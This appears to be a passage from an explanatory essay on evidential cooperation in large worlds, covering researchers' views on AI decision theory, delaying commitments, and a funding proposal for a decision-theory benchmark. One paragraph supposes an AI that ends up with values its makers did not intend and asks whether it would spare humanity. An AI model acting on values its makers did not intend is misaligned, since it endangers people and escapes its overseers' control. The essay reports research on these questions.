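Finnveden would leave most decisions about ECL to our descendants, who should know much more about which values exist elsewhere and may have to decide what to do with large parts of the universe. In the meantime, he would concentrate on avoiding irreversible mistakes. People or AI systems might rush into unwise commitments. They might also learn too much too soon and so lose influence, because an evidential decision theorist can influence only what she hasn't yet found out. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until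 they and we are more competent.

If we wait until we know more about which aliens' values to promote, we avoid using up resources on the wrong ones. Waiting helps only if our successors are willing and able to reason well about the question, which is why both Oesterheld and Finnveden discuss AI.

Oesterheld would rather make sure that an AI reasons well about decision theory than build one to directly pursue the compromise between all cooperators' values. An AI that reasons well could work out the compromise itself, correct our errors, and stop cooperating if it discovered that there was nobody to cooperate with. If ECL turned out to be a mistake, an AI built to pursue the compromise would be serving aliens and getting nothing in return. He can imagine that making sure AI reasons well about decision theory is among the most effective things altruists could do.

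The AI's initial values would still matter. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilisations each build an AI, and all the AIs join the same compromise. Each civilisation then determines 1/*m* of the values that all *m* AIs promote. This gives it as much total influence as complete control of one AI would, and cooperation should allow that influence to achieve more.

Finnveden also considers AI that ends up with values its makers didn't intend. If such an AI accepted ECL, it might spare humanity, provided enough distant agents wanted civilisations like ours to survive. It might also trade with distant civilisations and avoid fighting them. He thinks influencing such an AI's behaviour could be valuable, but finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm.

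Manifund's *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal for work by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, argues that some of this work is urgent. An agent that follows causal decision theory will want its successors to follow something similar, so an early bias towards that theory could become permanent. The proposal warns that AI companies could create this bias without noticing, because training AI systems in settings with several agents mostly makes them behave like causal decision theorists. People who get their ideas about decision theory from those systems might then adopt the same views. The team has built a benchmark to measure how well AI systems reason about these problems, and plans to test ways of improving that reasoning.

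One of the project's funders, Thomas Larsen, thought it somewhat likely that the team would make no progress, and wasn't sure that progress would do more good than harm. He supported it anyway because he trusted the team and thought somebody should work on the problem. ECL isn't currently a priority even at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where researchers did some of the main work on it.
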